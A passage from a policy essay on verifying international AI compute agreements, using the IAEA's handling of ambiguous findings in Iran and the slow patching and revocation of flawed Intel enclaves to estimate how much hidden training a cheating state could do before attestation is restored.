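Some cases will remain ambiguous, and a prover might try to combine many small, deniable violations into a large one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests partial penalties to deter this. The penalties would have to be mild and reversible, because in the example there is still a 22% chance that the prover is innocent after two independent alarms.

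### Particles at Fordow

The IAEA handled an ambiguous alarm of this kind in 2023. In January, it took samples at Fordow, an underground Iranian plant that enriches uranium. Egypt Independent reports that the samples contained particles enriched to 83.7%, close to the 90% needed for a nuclear weapon. Iran had declared enrichment only up to 60%. The agency told Iran that the particles didn't match its declaration and asked where they came from.

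According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023), inspectors also found on 21 January that two groups of centrifuges were connected in a way that Iran had not declared. On 1 February, the agency told Iran that it would inspect the plant more often and more intensively.

These two findings called for different treatment. Iran had changed the connections without notice, which the IAEA (2023) described in March as contrary to its obligations, and nobody had to establish a motive. The particles, however, could have come from deliberate enrichment or from an accident, so the two sides began technical discussions. An AI treaty could likewise require notice of changes to cabling or firmware, so that the verifier could establish a breach without determining what the prover had used the chips for.

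Iran said the particles were a by-product of fluctuations in the enrichment process. The IAEA found this "not inconsistent" with its data, according to Stephanie Liechtenstein's *International Atomic Energy Agency Reports Seen by AP Say Iran Resolves 2 Inquiries by Inspectors* (2023). The agency had no further questions "at this stage", according to The National's *Iran has resolved two inquiries from inspectors, IAEA report says* (2023). It also installed an enrichment monitor at Fordow for the first time, to detect such variations sooner, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief*.

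The agency reported this outcome on 31 May, 130 days after it found the altered connections. More frequent inspections made the wait less dangerous, but a 100-chip training run could have finished in that time.

A finding of "not inconsistent" is also weak clearance. The Institute for Science and International Security (2023), a think tank critical of Iran's nuclear programme, pointed out that the IAEA could reopen such a finding. In a separate case, the agency accepted a possible explanation for uranium particles at the Marivan site and stopped treating the matter as outstanding, but it still held that undeclared nuclear-related activities had taken place there (IAEA, 2025).

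In September 2023, Iran still had no technically credible explanation for uranium at two further sites. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports No Progress on Iran Probe* describes four Western governments urging the agency's board to prepare further action. The agency could investigate and report, but its member states had to decide how to respond when a question went unanswered.

### How vendors restore trust

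When the cause turns out to be a broken enclave, the verifier needs a way to trust the chips again. Intel's procedure works as follows:

1. Intel writes a repair for the processor's lowest-level software. On older systems, motherboard makers have to include it in an update to the machine's start-up firmware.
2. The owner installs the update and restarts the machine, which derives new keys for the repaired version.
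3. Intel changes its reference data so that reports from the old version no longer count as fully trusted.
4. The machine attests again, and its users decide whether to give it new secrets.

Van Schaik and colleagues measured how long manufacturers took to release the repairs. They searched updates from six manufacturers for repairs to six flaws in Intel's older enclaves and found about 5,300 cases in which a product first received one. The typical manufacturer took 52 days after a flaw became public to offer repairs for half of the products that eventually got one. HP took 25 days and Lenovo 125. These figures understate the delay because they leave out products that were never repaired and measure when an update became available, not when owners installed it.

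Revocation can be even slower. Intel disclosed one set of flaws on 9 August 2022, and two months later its attestation service still rated affected machines as trusted. Intel had planned to change this by March 2023. After van Schaik and colleagues reported their findings, it moved the date for some machines up to 29 November 2022, 112 days after disclosure. It made the change for popular servers and desktops in January 2023.

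Van Schaik and colleagues couldn't count the machines that stayed unpatched because they couldn't check installed versions remotely. They suspect there were many, since owners had to install the updates by hand and a failed update could damage the motherboard. Software makers also had a commercial reason to tolerate old versions. For example, the Blu-ray player PowerDVD accepted machines that Intel had marked as out of date, and the researchers extracted attestation keys from such machines.

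Newer Intel servers can load the repair through the operating system and update their attestation status without waiting for a motherboard maker. When Intel disclosed another flaw, Downfall, in August 2023, it published the data for rejecting unpatched machines the same day. Gloria Z argues that verifiers should treat old versions as insecure as soon as a repair exists. A treaty registry could enforce this rule and give the verifier a count of the machines still unpatched, which van Schaik and colleagues lacked.

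### Every attestation fails overnight

Suppose researchers publish a software flaw that lets anyone who controls a server forge its attestations, and the flaw affects every chip in the example centre. This would put 10,000 reports in doubt at once. Because the doubts share a cause, they count as a single alarm, which provides no evidence of whether the prover has cheated.

| Evidence | Value after the break |
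|---|---|
| Past attestations from the flawed version | Show only what the prover claimed |
| Chip logs whose hashes the verifier holds | The prover can't alter them now, but they may have been false from the start |
| Tap hashes, if the prover still has the traffic | The verifier can audit them again in full |
| Tap hashes, if the prover has deleted the traffic | The verifier can't recheck the work |
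| Power readings, memory wipes and physical inspections | Unchanged, if they didn't rely on the enclaves |

A prover may know about a flaw before it is published. Intel knew of Downfall for nearly a year before announcing it, and a government might have found the flaw earlier. Unless the verifier can establish when the prover learned of the new flaw, it has to distrust every attestation made since the flawed version went into use.

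How far back the verifier can audit depends on how long the prover keeps its traffic. To protect users' privacy, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests storing this data only briefly, perhaps for days. With a seven-day limit, the verifier could recheck only the last week of a 116-day run. Storing the data costs only roughly 0.01% as much as processing it. A good compromise would be for the verifier to choose a random sample of hashes each day, without seeing the data, and for the prover to keep only the matching traffic for at least 120 days.

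In the first week, the verifier can repeat 300 stored computations, which gives a 95% chance of finding a false record if 1% are false. Inspectors can check that the registered chips are present, and meters on each pod can expose chips that are working while the prover reports them as idle. These checks would probably reveal 1,000 chips on a forbidden run but are much less likely to reveal 100, because a 1% error in estimating how fast the declared work should run would hide that many.

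The next table shows how much forbidden computation could take place before attestation works again, in multiples of the $10^{24}$-FLOP limit. The shortest delay assumes a repair through the operating system; Microsoft released half of its updates for the six older flaws within a week. The other two delays, 52 and 112 days, come from the Intel cases.

| Hidden chips | 7 days | 52 days | 112 days |
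|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 4.5 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 6 | 45 | 97 |

If the other checks keep the hidden share to 1%, even the slowest of these recoveries ends just before a new run reaches the limit. A treaty that relied on attestation alone would be in the bottom row, where the prover passes the limit in 28 hours. The table counts computation only from the night of publication, and a prover that had secretly used 100 chips for the whole year before would already have performed 3.2 times the permitted amount.

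Patching alone doesn't restore trust, because a prover might have copied long-term keys or kept some machines on the old version. Inspectors should re-enrol each repaired server in person. Shavit expects one inspector to carry out 1,000 inspections a year, or about four per working day. At that rate, 20 inspectors could re-enrol the centre's 1,250 servers in 16 working days.

Meanwhile, the verifier can begin the monthly wipes of memory and disks, which keep any single pod below the limit if no copy survives elsewhere. The first wipe would destroy evidence of past cheating along with any unfinished run, so inspectors should seal copies of a random sample in the prover's building beforehand.

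The IAEA's experience in Iran shows how much harder recovery is when there are no records. From February 2021, Iran withheld the agency's surveillance recordings but let the equipment keep running. In June 2022, it had the equipment removed, including 27 cameras. The agency said that if Iran returned to full compliance, inspectors could compare the stored recordings with Iran's declarations, but that the later period without recordings would leave considerable uncertainty. The agency would have to establish a new baseline and could not rule out that Iran had made many more centrifuges during that period.

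For an AI treaty, a new baseline would mean counting the chips, wiping them and issuing new keys. It would not remove a model that the prover had already finished and copied elsewhere. Aarne and Petrie think an agreement can recover from such a shock if neither side has gained too large a lead, and that a state caught cheating could help by temporarily accepting more intrusive inspections. They also warn that under a treaty that only verifies, both sides keep large numbers of unrestricted chips, so a collapse could start a very fast race. If both sides use the same flawed chips, they lose the ability to check on each other at the same time. The two sides should therefore agree in advance that, if this happens, they will immediately stop deleting records, admit extra inspectors and begin the wipes.

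If the flaw is physical, there may be no patch, and a prover could extract the new keys as easily as the old ones. The emergency checks would then have to continue until better chips replaced the flawed ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that this could take two to five years. Without regular wipes, 100 hidden chips could perform more than six times the permitted computation in the first two years.
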